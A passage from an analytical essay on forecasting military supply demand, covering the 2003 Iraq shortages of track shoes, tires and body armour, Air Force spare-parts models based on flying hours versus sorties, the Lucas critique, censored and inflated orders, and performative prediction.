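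The ration forecast also caused less harm. After the 1991 war the agency had paid to keep extra manufacturing capacity, and producers raised output quickly enough that the agency never reported a backlog of ration orders. Some units still came within two days of running out of food, partly because trucks to move it were scarce.

### How much of the shortage came from forecasting

GAO lists inaccurate forecasts among the causes of four of the seven shortages: track shoes, tires, rations and lithium batteries. It never names forecasting as the only cause and does not estimate how much each cause contributed. Two of the other items, body armour and armoured Humvees, ran short after commanders decided to issue them far more widely.

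The last of the seven items, generators for the Marines' amphibious assault vehicles, ran short almost entirely because of distribution problems, which a perfect forecast would not have fixed. One battalion ordered 84 generators in the first half of 2003. Supply depots sent 140 to the theater, but the battalion received only 15. Neither the Marine Corps nor the auditors could find the other 125.

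Helicopter rotor blades, by contrast, did not run short. The Marines took the 16 blades they had forecast for their UH-1N helicopters and ordered 22 more by August 2004. The supply system filled those orders within two months, so the low forecast did little harm.

A correct forecast in the autumn of 2002 could have prevented much of the shortage of track shoes, provided that Goodyear could have increased production sooner. Goodyear was making 17,000 Abrams shoes a month from December 2002, 20,000 in May 2003 and 25,000 in July. Had it made 25,000 a month from December to April, it would have produced 40,000 more shoes before May, slightly more than the gap of about 35,000 between May's demand and May's output. The Army invested $5.2 million in the company's facilities during the war to help it reach 25,000 a month.

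The Army would also have had to pay for the shoes, and it was not fully funding even the existing forecasts, which were too low. In October 2002 TACOM estimated that it needed nearly $1.4 billion for all its items and had authority to commit about $900 million. In April 2003, as orders for Abrams shoes doubled, Goodyear's track-shoe plant was in danger of closing because TACOM could not award contracts steadily. Over the fiscal year, units requested $257.4 million worth of Abrams and Bradley shoes, and TACOM bought $151 million worth. The Department of Defense disputed that money was a serious obstacle. It wrote that the Army was never "out of money" and that officials had considered its requests for funds quickly. The auditors found that the Army's own review of those requests took months.

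The money released in October 2002 came from a budget officials had prepared two years earlier, using the requirements of that time. When TACOM asked for more, each level of command wanted a justification based on past sales. Peacetime demand therefore held purchases down twice, first through the forecast and again when officials decided whether to fund a higher forecast. The Defense Logistics Agency avoided the second problem by revising its requirements throughout the year and taking them straight to the Pentagon's comptroller, who often released funds within days.

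For truck tires, a low war reserve requirement contributed more to the shortage than a lack of money. A full reserve of 259 tires would have covered about a day and a half of April's demand. For Humvee tires, the two causes were more evenly balanced. TACOM raised the reserve requirement to 7,908 in March 2003 but had only 1,483 on hand, and a full reserve would have covered about half of June's demand.

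Slow distribution added to the shortage. At one point after the main combat phase, the 4th Infantry Division needed 23,626 Abrams track shoes. The supply system had shipped 8,002 and the division had received 1,028. About 70% of the missing shoes had never left a depot or factory, and the other 30% were in transit. Of the missing Bradley shoes, 87% had never left. These figures cover one division at one time, but they suggest that faster trucks and better tracking would have solved only the smaller part of its problem. Distribution was probably the larger problem in the first weeks of the war. TACOM could still meet demand for track shoes then, but the first shipment of spare parts took nearly two weeks to reach combat forces because food, water, ammunition and fuel had priority.

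Forecasting errors were the earliest cause of the track-shoe and tire shortages, and probably a large one, but better forecasts alone would not have ended the shortages.

### What the Army changed afterwards

The Army later updated its war reserve models with consumption data from Iraq, and the Marine Corps based its war reserve planning on actual wartime use, according to GAO's follow-up on its recommendations. The Army did not adopt a faster way to approve money for wartime parts.

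Even obvious corrections were uneven. In December 2003 TACOM manually raised the reserve requirement for Abrams track shoes from 5,230 to 32,686, less than the demand in the peak month of May. The requirement for 5-ton truck tires was still 259 in October 2004, when the reserve held two tires.

Several years of wartime records did not make ordinary forecasts accurate either. GAO's *Defense Inventory* (2009) examined Army parts from 2004 to 2007, excluding communications equipment. On average, the Army held $3.6 billion of parts beyond its current requirements and was short of $3.5 billion of others. Item managers most often blamed changes in demand. Using a long average contributes to both problems because it lags behind both rises and falls in demand.

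In October 2008, more than five years after the invasion, the Army told all its managers to shorten the standard forecasting period from 24 months to 12. In the track-shoe illustration, the shorter period would have raised the forecast at the end of May 2003 from about 13,500 to about 15,800.

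## Aircraft spares in the 1991 Gulf War

In the 1991 Gulf War, the US Air Force expected its planes to use far more of many spare parts than they did, largely because it assumed that demand rose in proportion to flying hours. The Army made the opposite error in 2003, when it went into Iraq with forecasts that were too low for tracks and tires.

### Demand per flying hour

For decades the Air Force forecast demand for a part by multiplying the hours it planned to fly by a consumption factor, the number of demands per flying hour in peacetime records. *Aligning Demand for Spare Parts With Their Underlying Failure Modes* (Kephart and Roberts, 1995), a thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology, describes the main system for buying spares, which averaged eight quarters of history and treated flying hours as the only cause of demand. An earlier thesis there, *The Use of Time Series Analysis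 to Develop Spares Requirements Forecasts* (Taylor, 1983), had reported "a growing suspicion" that demand was not proportional to hours. Taylor worried that a force supplied using these forecasts might run short in a war.

The flying-hour method assumes that an hour flown in war uses as many parts as an hour flown in peace. Many failures come from events that happen once or a few times per flight, such as switching on the electronics, taking off and landing. A longer flight adds hours without adding many of these events.

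Suppose a wing flies 1,000 sorties (missions by a single aircraft) a month in peacetime. Each lasts 1.5 hours, and the wing replaces 300 radios a month, or 0.2 per flying hour. In war, it flies the same number of sorties, but each lasts three hours. Flying hours rise from 1,500 to 3,000, so a forecast based on flying hours rises to 600 radios. If radios fail mostly when crews switch them on, take off or land, the wing will still need about 300.

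More generally, when failures follow sorties, the peacetime rate per hour is the number of demands per sortie divided by the length of a peacetime sortie. Multiplying that rate by wartime hours gives

forecast = actual demand × (wartime sortie length ÷ peacetime sortie length)

The forecast is too high by the ratio of wartime to peacetime sortie length if wartime sorties are longer, and too low if they are shorter. If the wing flew 2,000 sorties of 45 minutes, its flying hours would stay at 1,500 and the forecast at 300 radios, but it would need 600.

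The error rarely shows up in peacetime records because the average length of a training sortie changes little from month to month. Flying hours and sorties therefore rise and fall together, and a model based on either one does equally well in a backtest.

### Fighters that flew longer than planned

Operation Desert Storm drove Iraqi forces out of Kuwait in January and February 1991. *Using Sorties vs. Flying Hours to Predict Aircraft Spares Demand* (Sherbrooke 1997), a report for the Logistics Management Institute, which did research for the Pentagon, covers the first 30 days. F-15C fighters based at Tabuk, Saudi Arabia, flew 236% of the hours in the war plan but only 85% of the sorties, so the average sortie was about 2.8 times as long as planned. Forecasts of demand per flying hour were more than 25% too high for 84% of items and more than 25% too low for 9%. A forecast based purely on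 sorties came closest for 214 items, and one based purely on hours came closest for 58. For the F-16, the counts were 117 and 23.

There was an earlier sign of this in a 1988 exercise. A fighter squadron flew a simulated war with a kit of spares sized partly by the flying-hour method, and it used only about 35% of the kit, according to Kephart and Roberts.

To find out what did drive demand, Sherbrooke assembled records of more than 700,000 sorties by 24 types of aircraft, flown between 1993 and 1996, and matched them to the parts that mechanics removed afterwards. The analysis fitted a line for each type:

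demand per sortie = a × [1 + b × (hours flown − 1)]

Here *a* is the demand from a one-hour sortie and *b* is the extra share that each further hour adds. Demand depends only on the number of sorties if *b* is zero, and is proportional to flying hours if *b* is 100%, as the Air Force assumed. The average *b* was 12%, or 7% after adjusting for deferred maintenance. Mechanics leave minor repairs until the day's flying is over, so faults from earlier sorties are counted against the last one, which tends to be slightly longer.

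Sherbrooke recommended a planning figure of about 10%. In the radio example, lengthening sorties from 1.5 to three hours would then raise demand per sortie by 14%, giving 343 radios instead of the 600 in the flying-hour forecast.

Some of Sherbrooke's choices made flying hours look more important than they were, which strengthens the result. He dropped the shortest sorties, which often had high demand because a fault had cut them short, and the longest, which had low demand. Where the fitted line sloped downward, he counted the slope as zero in the average.

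When records from all bases flying the A-10, a ground-attack aircraft, were pooled, each extra hour of sortie length appeared to add 51% to demand for parts, even after the adjustment. But the regular Air Force bases flew slightly longer sorties than the reserve bases and replaced 2.4 times as many parts per sortie, possibly because they practised more with weapons. When Sherbrooke analyzed the two groups separately, the figure fell to 6%. A forecaster who used the pooled figure would have predicted far more demand for A-10 parts on long wartime sorties than the separate analysis supports.

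In 1993 the Air Force adopted war plans with longer sorties. Under the flying-hour rule, these plans would have added $1.1 billion to the gross requirement for spares kits, before subtracting parts already in stock. The Air Force stopped using the new plans to calculate purchases until it had a solution. After it accepted Sherbrooke's result, total spending needed only modest changes, although much of the money moved from some parts to others.

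### A peacetime model tried on wartime demand

Most of the sorties Sherbrooke studied were flown after the war. *Estimating Depot Maintenance Resources Consistent With Changing Force Structure Policies* (Wallace, 1993), from the same institute, compared a model fitted to peacetime data with demand recorded during the Gulf operation.

The clearest case is the C-5, a very large transport plane. In peacetime its crews practised landings and made three or four per sortie, but during the airlift to the Gulf they made only slightly more than one. Wallace used peacetime records to estimate how the average flying time between removals of parts varied with flying hours per landing, then used that relationship to rescale the old consumption rates.

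| Aircraft and period | Actual demands | Forecast from peacetime rate per flying hour | Forecast rescaled for landings |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-5 fleet, August to September 1990 | 3,964 | 13,393 | 6,846 |
| C-5 fleet, December 1990 to January 1991 | 5,076 | 12,757 | 6,001 |
| F-15Cs from one base, January to February 1991 | 667 | 1,338 | about 620 |

Wallace reports that rescaling improved the predictions by at least 70%, measured as the share of the original error it removed. The reductions were 69%, 88% and 94% in the three cases. In the first case, the original forecast was more than three times actual demand, and the rescaled forecast was still 73% too high. Wallace's summary describes the improvement as one in predicting depot repairs, but the figures count demands for parts in the kits that squadrons take to war.

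The coefficients came from peacetime data alone, but a planner in July 1990 could not have forecast demand as well. Wallace chose landings after seeing that the C-5 had needed far fewer parts in the Gulf than expected, and the rescaling requires the wartime sortie length and number of landings, which nobody knew in advance.

Three comparisons are also very few, partly because of how the Air Force handled its records. It had no portable system for entering maintenance data at remote bases. Its item managers regarded the war as an anomaly and mainly wanted to remove it from their spares calculations, much as Defense Department rules still tell managers to adjust or exclude atypical data. Someone also mistakenly overwrote a tape holding the history of all supply transactions during the operation. Wallace was left with the snapshots that the Air Force had used to evaluate its kits.

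### Why aircraft broke more often

Demand for parts is only one measure of how war affects aircraft. *United States Air Force Fighter Support in Operation Desert Storm* (Pyles and Shulman, 1995), a RAND study, uses another, the share of sorties after which the crew reported a fault that mechanics had to fix before the next mission. The Air Force calls such a fault a Code 3 break, while a Code 2 fault can wait.

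The study followed ten types of combat aircraft from August 1990, when they began deploying to the Gulf, to February 1991. For eight types, the break rate did not rise on arrival. Host-country limits at first kept attack aircraft from flying low or dropping practice weapons, so crews did not use many of the systems that might have failed. The F-15Cs, however, went straight to patrolling near the Kuwaiti border with all their systems in use, and they broke two to three times as often per sortie as F-15Cs at home.

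During the war, every type except the EF-111A, a radar-jamming aircraft, and the F-111E, a bomber, broke about twice as often per sortie as home-based aircraft had before the fighting. By contrast, when F-15s deployed to Europe in 1980 to simulate combat, 7.1% of sorties ended in a break, compared with 12.5% at home, according to a report that Sherbrooke reviews.

Part of the wartime increase came from crews reporting as Code 3 some faults that they would have rated Code 2 in peacetime. In peacetime, the navigation system on the F-117A stealth aircraft had many Code 2 faults but almost no Code 3 breaks. During the war, its Code 3 breaks rose and its Code 2 faults fell, because pilots can tolerate a small navigation error on a training flight but not when aiming a bomb. Commanders had also told crews not to take unnecessary risks.

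Judgement does not explain everything, since total F-117A faults rose from 0.29 per sortie at home to 0.36 among deployed aircraft. Pyles and Shulman used aborted flights to check whether harder flying was responsible. Crews usually abort soon after switching on the aircraft or taking off, before a long or violent flight can damage it, so aborts would have stayed level if harder flying alone had caused the extra breaks. Among the aircraft whose break rates rose, only the A-10 clearly fits that pattern.

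Some jammer faults on deployed EF-111As went undetected because crews could not test the jammers freely without revealing what the United States knew about Iraqi air defences. Once Iraq switched off many of its radars, crews also had little way of telling whether the jamming worked. The aircraft's recorded break rate fell, but this is weak evidence of how many jammers were faulty.

The doubling of breaks per sortie probably matches the old flying-hour rule only by coincidence. Deployed fighters flew about twice as many sorties a day as those at home, and about 4.5 times as many hours. With twice the breaks per sortie, they had about four times the breaks per day, close to the increase in hours. F-117A combat sorties averaged 5.2 hours, against 1.5 in peacetime, so the rule would predict about 3.5 times as many faults per combat sortie. But total faults per sortie rose by about a quarter,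 although that count also includes training flights before the war. A break also does not always create demand for a part, since mechanics may be able to correct a fault without a replacement.

The same war also produced large underestimates of demand. Fighters carried pods that jam enemy radar, but squadrons used them so little in peacetime that the records were a poor guide to how often they would fail. At several bases, pods broke faster than the repair shops could test and fix them. The Air Force sent replacements from units at home, and some of those units had as few as four working pods by the end of the war.

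Pyles and Shulman conclude that prewar predictions could not have been accurate and that experience from Desert Storm cannot improve later ones, so they favour faster repair and transport over better forecasting. They make a strong case that nobody could have predicted how breaks would vary from system to system. But they go too far in saying the war cannot improve later forecasts, because the Gulf experience led Wallace to base forecasts on landings and the Air Force to base them on sorties, and both improved on the old rule.

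### Demand was already erratic in peacetime

Even in peacetime, parts demand was harder to predict than the Air Force assumed in its models. Crawford (1988), in *Variability in the Demands for Aircraft Spare Parts*, compared these assumptions with actual records and described the differences as "pervasive and important". The number of parts in repair at any time varied even more than demand did. Crawford warned that this reduced confidence in calculated stock requirements and in estimates of what a force could do with the stock it had.

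The simplest model treats failures as independent random events that occur at a constant rate. The variance of demand then equals its average, so a part that averages four demands a month has a standard deviation of two. Real demand usually varies more than this. One important reason, according to a later RAND study, *Modeling and Forecasting the Demand for Aircraft Recoverable Spare Parts* (Adams, Abell and Isaacson, 1993), is that the underlying rate drifts over time while the models hold it fixed.

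Even if a planner knew that a part averaged exactly four demands a month, and that rate never changed, monthly demand would fall between three and five only about 55% of the time. Some of the large forecast errors for F-15C parts in Desert Storm would therefore have happened in peacetime too. But chance alone would have made forecasts too low about as often as too high, and in Desert Storm they were too high roughly nine times as often as too low.

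Better statistical methods can reduce errors in forecasting peacetime demand. Adams and colleagues gave recent quarters more weight than old ones and cut forecast errors for frequently ordered parts by roughly 40 to 50% over horizons of ten to thirteen quarters. Their method follows drift in peacetime demand more closely, but they state that it does not solve the problem of wartime demand rates.

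### How far a better driver carries

Planners call the quantity that a forecast multiplies, such as hours, sorties or landings, the *driver* of demand. A driver is useful in peace and war if demand per unit of it is about the same in both. This is more likely when the driver is closely related to the physical cause of failure.

In 1993, according to Sherbrooke, F-15 fighters from Langley, Virginia, averaged 3.26 hours and 0.33 demands for parts per sortie on combat patrols in the Gulf region, compared with 1.32 hours and 0.39 demands in combat training at home. Demand per sortie was only about 15% lower on patrol, but a planner who applied the hourly rate from training would have forecast almost three times as many parts as the patrols needed.

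However, demand on those patrols fell from 0.43 to 0.23 per sortie between August and the end of 1993, even as the sorties grew slightly longer. The average for the whole period was close to the training rate, but demand in the last eight weeks was about 40% below it. The patrols also took place after the war and put less strain on the aircraft than training flights in which pilots made turns at up to eight times the force of gravity.

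The factors that drive demand also differ by part. Demand for landing gear on the F-15 and F-16 did not rise with sortie length, while each extra hour per sortie added about 20% to demand for fire-control systems, which aim weapons, and 22 to 33% to demand for electronic warfare equipment. Some scheduled inspections fall due after a set number of flying hours, so flying hours are the right basis for forecasting them.

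The records make it difficult to decide whether to predict demand for each part from flying hours or from sorties. Maintenance staff at Langley sorted the F-15's systems by whether they thought demand depended on flying hours or sorties. When Sherbrooke tested the two lists, demand for systems on the flying-hour list depended on hours even less than demand for systems on the sortie list did. Kephart and Roberts tried to predict F-15C demand for each group of components from both hours and sorties, using records from 1993 and 1994. Their regression models fitted poorly and did badly on data held back for checking.

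Peacetime sorties also vary too little in length to show how long sorties affect demand for parts. Of the 7,020 training sorties from Langley in Sherbrooke's analysis, only 62 lasted 3.7 hours or more, so a forecast for a five-hour combat sortie extends the fitted line well beyond most of the data. Sherbrooke had wanted squadrons to fly longer peacetime sorties as an experiment, but the Air Force declined, mainly because of the cost and the disruption to training.

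A planner must also predict the variable that drives demand, such as sorties or flying hours. The 1991 war plan predicted the F-15C's sorties more accurately than its flying hours, overestimating sorties by less than a fifth but underestimating flying hours by more than half. This may not hold in another war. In 2003, an otherwise good forecast of rations was wrong because it used the wrong number of troops.

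Some wartime demand does not depend on flying hours or sorties. In October 1990 the F-117A wing tightened its limit for errors in the navigation system, because pilots would have to fly much farther to their targets than in training. Mechanics began removing units that had met the old limit, and repair shops had to bring the spares on the shelf up to the new standard, so demand rose for weeks before the first combat sortie.

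## How decisions made in war change the data (the Lucas critique)

When the F-117A wing tightened its limit for navigation errors, demand for spares rose even though the units were not wearing out any faster. Orders for parts reflect both what wears out and what people decide to do about it, and a model fitted to orders mixes the two. Economists have debated this problem, known as the Lucas critique, since the 1970s.

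### Lucas's argument

In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, attacked the way analysts used statistical models to compare government policies. They estimated equations from past data, which Lucas wrote in a general form:

next period's economy = F(this period's economy, policy, θ, chance)

Here θ (theta) stands for the coefficients, such as the share of an extra dollar that households spend. To compare two policies, an analyst put each into the equations and kept θ the same. Lucas objected that θ reflects the decisions of households and firms, which depend partly on the policy they expect. A new policy rule changes their expectations and therefore θ.

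One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Earlier estimates of its effect assumed that firms expected every tax change to be permanent. But governments use such credits to fight recessions, and a firm that expects a credit to end soon has a reason to buy now. Lucas calculated that a credit that stayed off for five years on average, and then on for one, could raise investment about 4.5 times as much as the earlier method implied. He expected a somewhat smaller ratio if firms adjusted more slowly than his example assumed.

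Lucas considered the problem "of only occasional significance" for short-term forecasting. Forecasters already revised their equations as new data came in, which works well if behaviour changes slowly. The exceptions are changes that people react to immediately, such as a tax surcharge announced as temporary. The outbreak of war is similar, because commanders can issue new orders on the first day.

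### The same trucks under two stocking rules

Take a battalion whose trucks wear out ten filters for every 10,000 miles they drive, in peace and in war. In peacetime the battalion keeps half a month's use on the shelf. Each month it orders the filters it used, plus or minus whatever brings the shelf to its new target:

orders = filters used + (new stock target − old stock target)

If miles are counted in units of 10,000, the battalion uses 10 × miles and its target is 5 × miles, so

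orders = 15 × miles this month − 5 × miles last month

A statistician with enough peacetime records would find both coefficients, and the equation would pass a peacetime backtest. Now war begins, and the commander tells the battalion to hold two months' use. The target becomes 20 × miles, and once the new rule has settled in, the equation is

orders = 30 × miles this month − 20 × miles last month

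| Month | Miles driven | Filters worn out | Orders predicted by the peacetime equation | Actual orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last month of peace | 100,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| First month of war | 300,000 | 300 | 400 | 850 |
| Second | 300,000 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Third | 400,000 | 400 | 450 | 600 |
| Fourth | 200,000 | 200 | 100 | 0 |

The predictions use the actual mileage, so the errors come entirely from the stocking rule. In the first month the battalion orders 850 filters, 300 to replace those it used and 550 to raise its stock from 50 to 600. In the fourth month its trucks wear out 200 filters, but it orders none because it has more than its new target requires. Over the four months of war it orders 1,750 filters and uses 1,200, leaving the other 550 on its shelves.

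A planner can still recover the wear factor from the orders, because the coefficients add up to 10 in both peacetime (15 and −5) and wartime (30 and −20). But the planner also needs to know the stocking rule. The wear factor alone would have given a forecast of 300 filters for the first month of war, even further from 850 than the peacetime equation's 400.

Lucas drew a similar conclusion about economic policy. Forecasters can hope to predict how people will respond to a rule that everyone understands in advance, but not to a series of unannounced decisions. If the army tells its depots that units will hold two months of stock in wartime, the depots can work out the 850 themselves. In 2003 the managers who bought parts for American tanks and trucks had no such guidance.

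### Body armour and armoured Humvees in Iraq

In the truck example, war changed how much stock units kept. In Iraq, commanders also changed who was entitled to an item. The US Army had planned to issue its new Interceptor body armour, a vest holding two ceramic plates, over eight years, at first only to groups such as infantry who fight on foot. In May 2003 it extended the entitlement to every soldier in Iraq. In October US Central Command, which ran the war, extended it to all American military personnel and Defense Department civilians in its region.

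According to GAO, worldwide demand for plates rose from 9,586 in the last quarter of 2002 to 108,808 in the first quarter of 2003 and 478,541 in the last. Demand for vests rose from 8,593 to 210,783 between the last quarters of 2002 and 2003. The main text of the audit compares these quarterly totals with monthly production, which makes the shortage look worse than it was. Factories made 49,746 plates in December 2003, so demand that quarter was about three times output, not almost ten times.

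At the end of 2002, a model of past orders would have been based on about 9,600 plates a quarter. The Army's multiplier from the 1991 Gulf War would have tripled that to about 29,000. Even a forecast that repeated the first-quarter figure for 2003 would have been too low by a factor of more than four at the end of the year. Knowing how quickly plates crack would not have helped either, because most of these orders were probably for people who had never had plates.

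A planner who knew about the October decision to equip everyone could have made a fair estimate of demand by multiplication. More than 280,000 American military personnel were in and around Iraq during the main combat phase, and at two plates each they needed about 560,000. Back orders, which are a different measure, peaked at a similar number, 597,739, in November 2003. Nobody could have predicted the decision from the 2002 records, but a planner could have asked how many plates it would take to equip everyone.

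Even that estimate would have needed to come early, because plates took at least three months to produce and manufacturers were short of ceramic tiles and backing material. Not everyone in Iraq had the armour until January 2004.

Before the war the Army wanted about 360 armoured Humvees a year. Units then asked for protection against roadside bombs, and the number required in the region rose from 1,407 in August 2003 to 3,279 in October, 4,149 in February 2004, 6,223 in June and 8,105 by September. The wartime figures came from commanders' requests, outside the normal forecasting system.

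The Army planned production of armoured Humvees as if each requirement were final. In February 2004 it agreed on a schedule that would meet that month's requirement by July without using the factory's full capacity, but by July the requirement had grown by half. Army depots making armour kits for existing Humvees slowed production as they approached their target of 8,400, and in August commanders raised the target to 13,872.

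One shortage also created demand for other items. Commanders wanted 1,407 more armoured Humvees to make up for Bradleys that could not move because they lacked track shoes. The requirement recorded for August 2003 was also 1,407, so the shortage of track shoes probably accounted for at least part of it. Armour also made trucks heavier, which GAO gives as one reason they used more tires. A model that forecast each item from its own past orders would have missed both connections.

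### Orders that overstate need

Units that expect a shortage have a reason to order more than they need. Suppose they need 100 filters a month in total, but the depot has only 50 a month to issue and fills the same share of every order. In the first month they order 100 and receive 50. Expecting the depot to fill half of each order again, they order 200 in the second month, but the depot still has only 50 and fills a quarter. They order 400 in the third month and 800 in the fourth.

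Suppose the depot's supply recovers to 100 filters in the fourth month. The depot fills an eighth of the orders, which gives units the 100 filters they need. The units have learned that they receive an eighth of what they ask for, so they order 800 again. The inflated orders continue after the shortage ends, and a model trained on them would forecast eight times the real need. Shoppers who stock up in a crisis distort sales records in a similar way.

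Units also order the same item twice, by mistake or out of worry, as some Marines did in Iraq. The Army rushed body armour to the troops so fast that it temporarily lost track of between 5,000 and 30,000 sets of plates, any of which could have been ordered again.

It is unclear how much of the recorded wartime demand in Iraq was inflated, but the Army used such records to plan for the next war. Demand for the disposable lithium batteries that powered radios and missile guidance systems averaged 250,000 a month during the operation. Officials multiplied this by six months and set a new war reserve requirement of more than 1.5 million batteries for the Army and Marine Corps. If a fifth of the orders were duplicates, the requirement was more than 300,000 batteries too high.

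### Records that understate need

Records of what depots issue understate demand when supply runs out, because issues stop at the amount available, however much units need. Statisticians call such demand *censored*. In April 2003 units ordered 330,600 lithium batteries while factories made 114,772. A model trained on that month's orders would have learned a very different level of demand from one trained on its deliveries.

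A forecaster who knows when supply ran out can partly correct for this by treating the amount issued in those months as a minimum. If a depot with 150 filters issues all of them, demand was at least 150. If supply was sufficient in many other months, the forecaster can use them to estimate how far demand usually rises above the amount available. But if supply ran out in every month of the war, the records set no upper limit on demand, and demand of 160 fits them as well as demand of 600. Records of shells fired in Ukraine have the same problem whenever gunners rationed their fire.

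The correction also depends on records of unfilled orders. Back-order figures for body armour do not exist for October 2002 to February 2003, when the force was building up for the invasion and the figures would have been most useful.

Some needs never appeared in military records because soldiers met them elsewhere. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that up to 10,000 people bought body armor vests with their own money and up to 20,000 bought plates. A unit may also stop ordering a part that never arrives.

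A planner with both kinds of record can often treat issues as a lower limit on need and orders as an upper limit. For batteries in April 2003, the upper limit would be roughly three times the lower. Need can fall outside these limits, since units may hoard what they receive or give up ordering, but the range reflects the uncertainty better than either figure alone.

### Forecasts that change the demand they predict

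A forecast can also change demand by influencing what people do. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction *performative* if it affects the outcome it predicts. If a bank expects a borrower to default and charges a higher interest rate, the higher payments make default more likely. A prediction can instead make its outcome less likely, as when drivers hear that a traffic jam is expected and take another road.

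*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) recounts that the economist Oskar Morgenstern believed any authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so make itself wrong. Later economists replied that a forecast can still come true after people react to it, as long as the outcome varies continuously with the forecast.

Perdomo and colleagues asked whether a forecaster can find such a forecast by retraining, which means fitting the model again to the data that appeared after its last use. They call a model *stable* if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model back. They prove that retraining leads to a single stable model if

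ε < γ/β

where ε measures how much the data move when the model changes, γ measures how sharply the error rises on either side of the best model, and β measures how quickly the slope of the error can change. For a forecast of one average, scored by squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition is that ε must be below 1.

Suppose a higher forecast puts more parts on the shelves, and mechanics then replace parts a little earlier, so that demand = 60 + 0.4 × forecast (ε = 0.4). A forecast of 200 produces demand of 140. If the forecaster uses each month's demand as the next forecast, demand then goes to 116, 106 and 103, approaching 100. Suppose instead that a high forecast alarms commanders into rationing, so that demand = 220 − 1.2 × forecast. A forecast of 100 would still be right, but a forecast of 110 produces demand of 88, followed by 114 and 83, and the swings keep growing. Both slopes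 are invented, and a planner would have to estimate the real ones.

The problem is more serious when a depot buys exactly what it forecasts and learns only from what it issues. If units need 300 filters a month and the depot forecasts 100, it buys 100, issues 100 and records demand of 100. Retraining then produces the same forecast, and a backtest shows no error, even though units are short 200 filters a month. Any other forecast up to 300 would also reproduce itself, because in that range each extra filter in the forecast adds one to recorded demand. ε is therefore exactly 1, and a single stable model is no longer guaranteed.

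This example is extreme, but the US Army came close to it in 2003, when officials asked for past sales as evidence before they would fund larger purchases. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) show in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that a stable model can be far from the best one available. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) concludes that forecasters can always find predictions that shape outcomes and still match them on average, but that such predictions are not always desirable.

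When people alter their own data to get a better decision, as loan applicants may do, Perdomo and colleagues treat this as a special case of performative prediction. Units that double their orders to get a larger share are doing the same thing. However, the theory assumes that using a given model always leads to the same distribution of data. In war the same forecast may lead to hoarding in one month and have no effect in the next, so retraining that worked in peacetime may stop working.

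A depot should keep a record of its forecasts as well as its orders. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats a published prediction as one of the causes of the outcome, and an analyst needs to know what the forecast was to estimate its effect. Even then, if the depot always calculated its forecast from past orders in the same way, the analyst could not easily separate the effect of the forecast from the effect of those orders.

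### Does the critique matter in practice?

Few economists dispute Lucas's logic, but they disagree about how often it matters. In 1983 Robert Engle, David Hendry and Jean-François Richard defined a property that can be used to test whether it matters in a given case. A driver of some outcome is *super exogenous* if an analyst can estimate the relation between the two without modelling what determines the driver, and if that relation stays the same when the driver starts to behave differently. To test for this, analysts find dates when the driver's behaviour shifted and check whether the relation shifted too. If the relation held, people's decisions did not disturb it in the way Lucas feared. *Exogeneity, Cointegration, and Economic Policy Analysis* (Ericsson, Hendry and Mizon, 1998) discusses super exogeneity among the conditions for reliable policy analysis.

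Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, examined every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's paper and found "virtually no evidence" of the effect. They also used demand for money in Britain to show how a test of super exogeneity can refute the critique for a particular relation, and reported that many other studies had done the same.

Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, reply that the tests were flawed. They simulated an economy in which the central bank becomes much tougher on inflation, as the US Federal Reserve did around 1980. This policy change altered the coefficients of a simple forecasting model and made its errors smaller. Standard tests usually missed the change in the coefficients because they assume that the errors are the same size before and after. When Lubik and Surico allowed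 the size of the errors to differ, they detected the change in both the simulations and US data.

Unequal noise can also make a test detect a change that didn't happen. Suppose average demand is the same over 54 months of peace and six of war, but the standard deviation of monthly orders rises from 20 to 100 when the war starts. The standard Chow test for a break would detect a change in the average almost half the time, although it should do so only 5% of the time. A military analyst therefore needs a version of the test that allows the noise to differ between peace and war.

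These replies show that some relations survive changes of policy. But most of the evidence comes from national economies in peacetime, where policy may have changed too little to alter behaviour noticeably. Extending body armour from infantry to everyone in the region was a far larger change.

A relation can also pass the test and still fail in war. Suppose a large exercise doubles the truck battalion's mileage for three months while the battalion keeps its peacetime stocking rule. The coefficients 15 and −5 predict orders throughout, so mileage appears to be super exogenous. The coefficients fail when the commander changes the stocking rule, and the exercise included no such change.

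### Separating wear from decisions

One way to use these results is to forecast the physical and human parts of demand separately:

orders = wear factor × activity + change in stock targets + first issues

In the first month of the truck battalion's war, the three terms are 300, 550 and 0. For armour plates in late 2003, first issues probably made up most of the total. The formula leaves out duplicate orders, which a planner should remove from the records before fitting a model.

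Each term needs its own data. Mechanics' records of the parts they remove are a better guide to wear than orders, because they leave out parts that units ordered for their shelves. Sherbrooke used such records to relate aircraft spares to sorties. Commanders set stock targets and first issues, so a planner has to ask them what they intend to do in a war, or calculate demand under several possible decisions.

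Wear can never be fully separated from decisions, because decisions also change how long parts stay in use, as the tighter limit on the F-117A wing and the added armour on trucks both did. A wear factor is therefore valid only for a particular load and replacement standard, and the test for super exogeneity can help show which changes leave it valid. Trials before a war could measure Humvee tire wear per mile with and without armour. The planner would still have to guess how many armoured vehicles commanders would want, a number that rose at least five times between August 2003 and September 2004.

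## Ammunition use from 1915 to 2026

Peacetime records are less useful for forecasting wartime use of ammunition than of truck tires, because a trial can measure how fast tires wear out, while armed forces fire only as much ammunition as their training budgets pay for. If an artillery battalion receives 2,000 practice shells a year, it fires about 2,000 a year, and its records are steady enough to easily meet the US Defense Department's conditions for a forecastable item. A model fitted to those records would do well in a peacetime backtest, but its forecasts would reflect only the size of the training budget.

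Wartime use depends on how many targets there are, what the enemy does and how much ammunition is left, none of which appears in training records. Small conflicts add a little evidence. *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, lists three operations in 2024 and 2025 in which American forces fired Tomahawk cruise missiles. They used at least 135 against the Houthi movement in Yemen, 24 against Iran in June 2025 and 16 in Nigeria that December. In the first month of the 2026 war with Iran they fired more than 850, nearly five times the total for those three operations.

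### How planners set requirements

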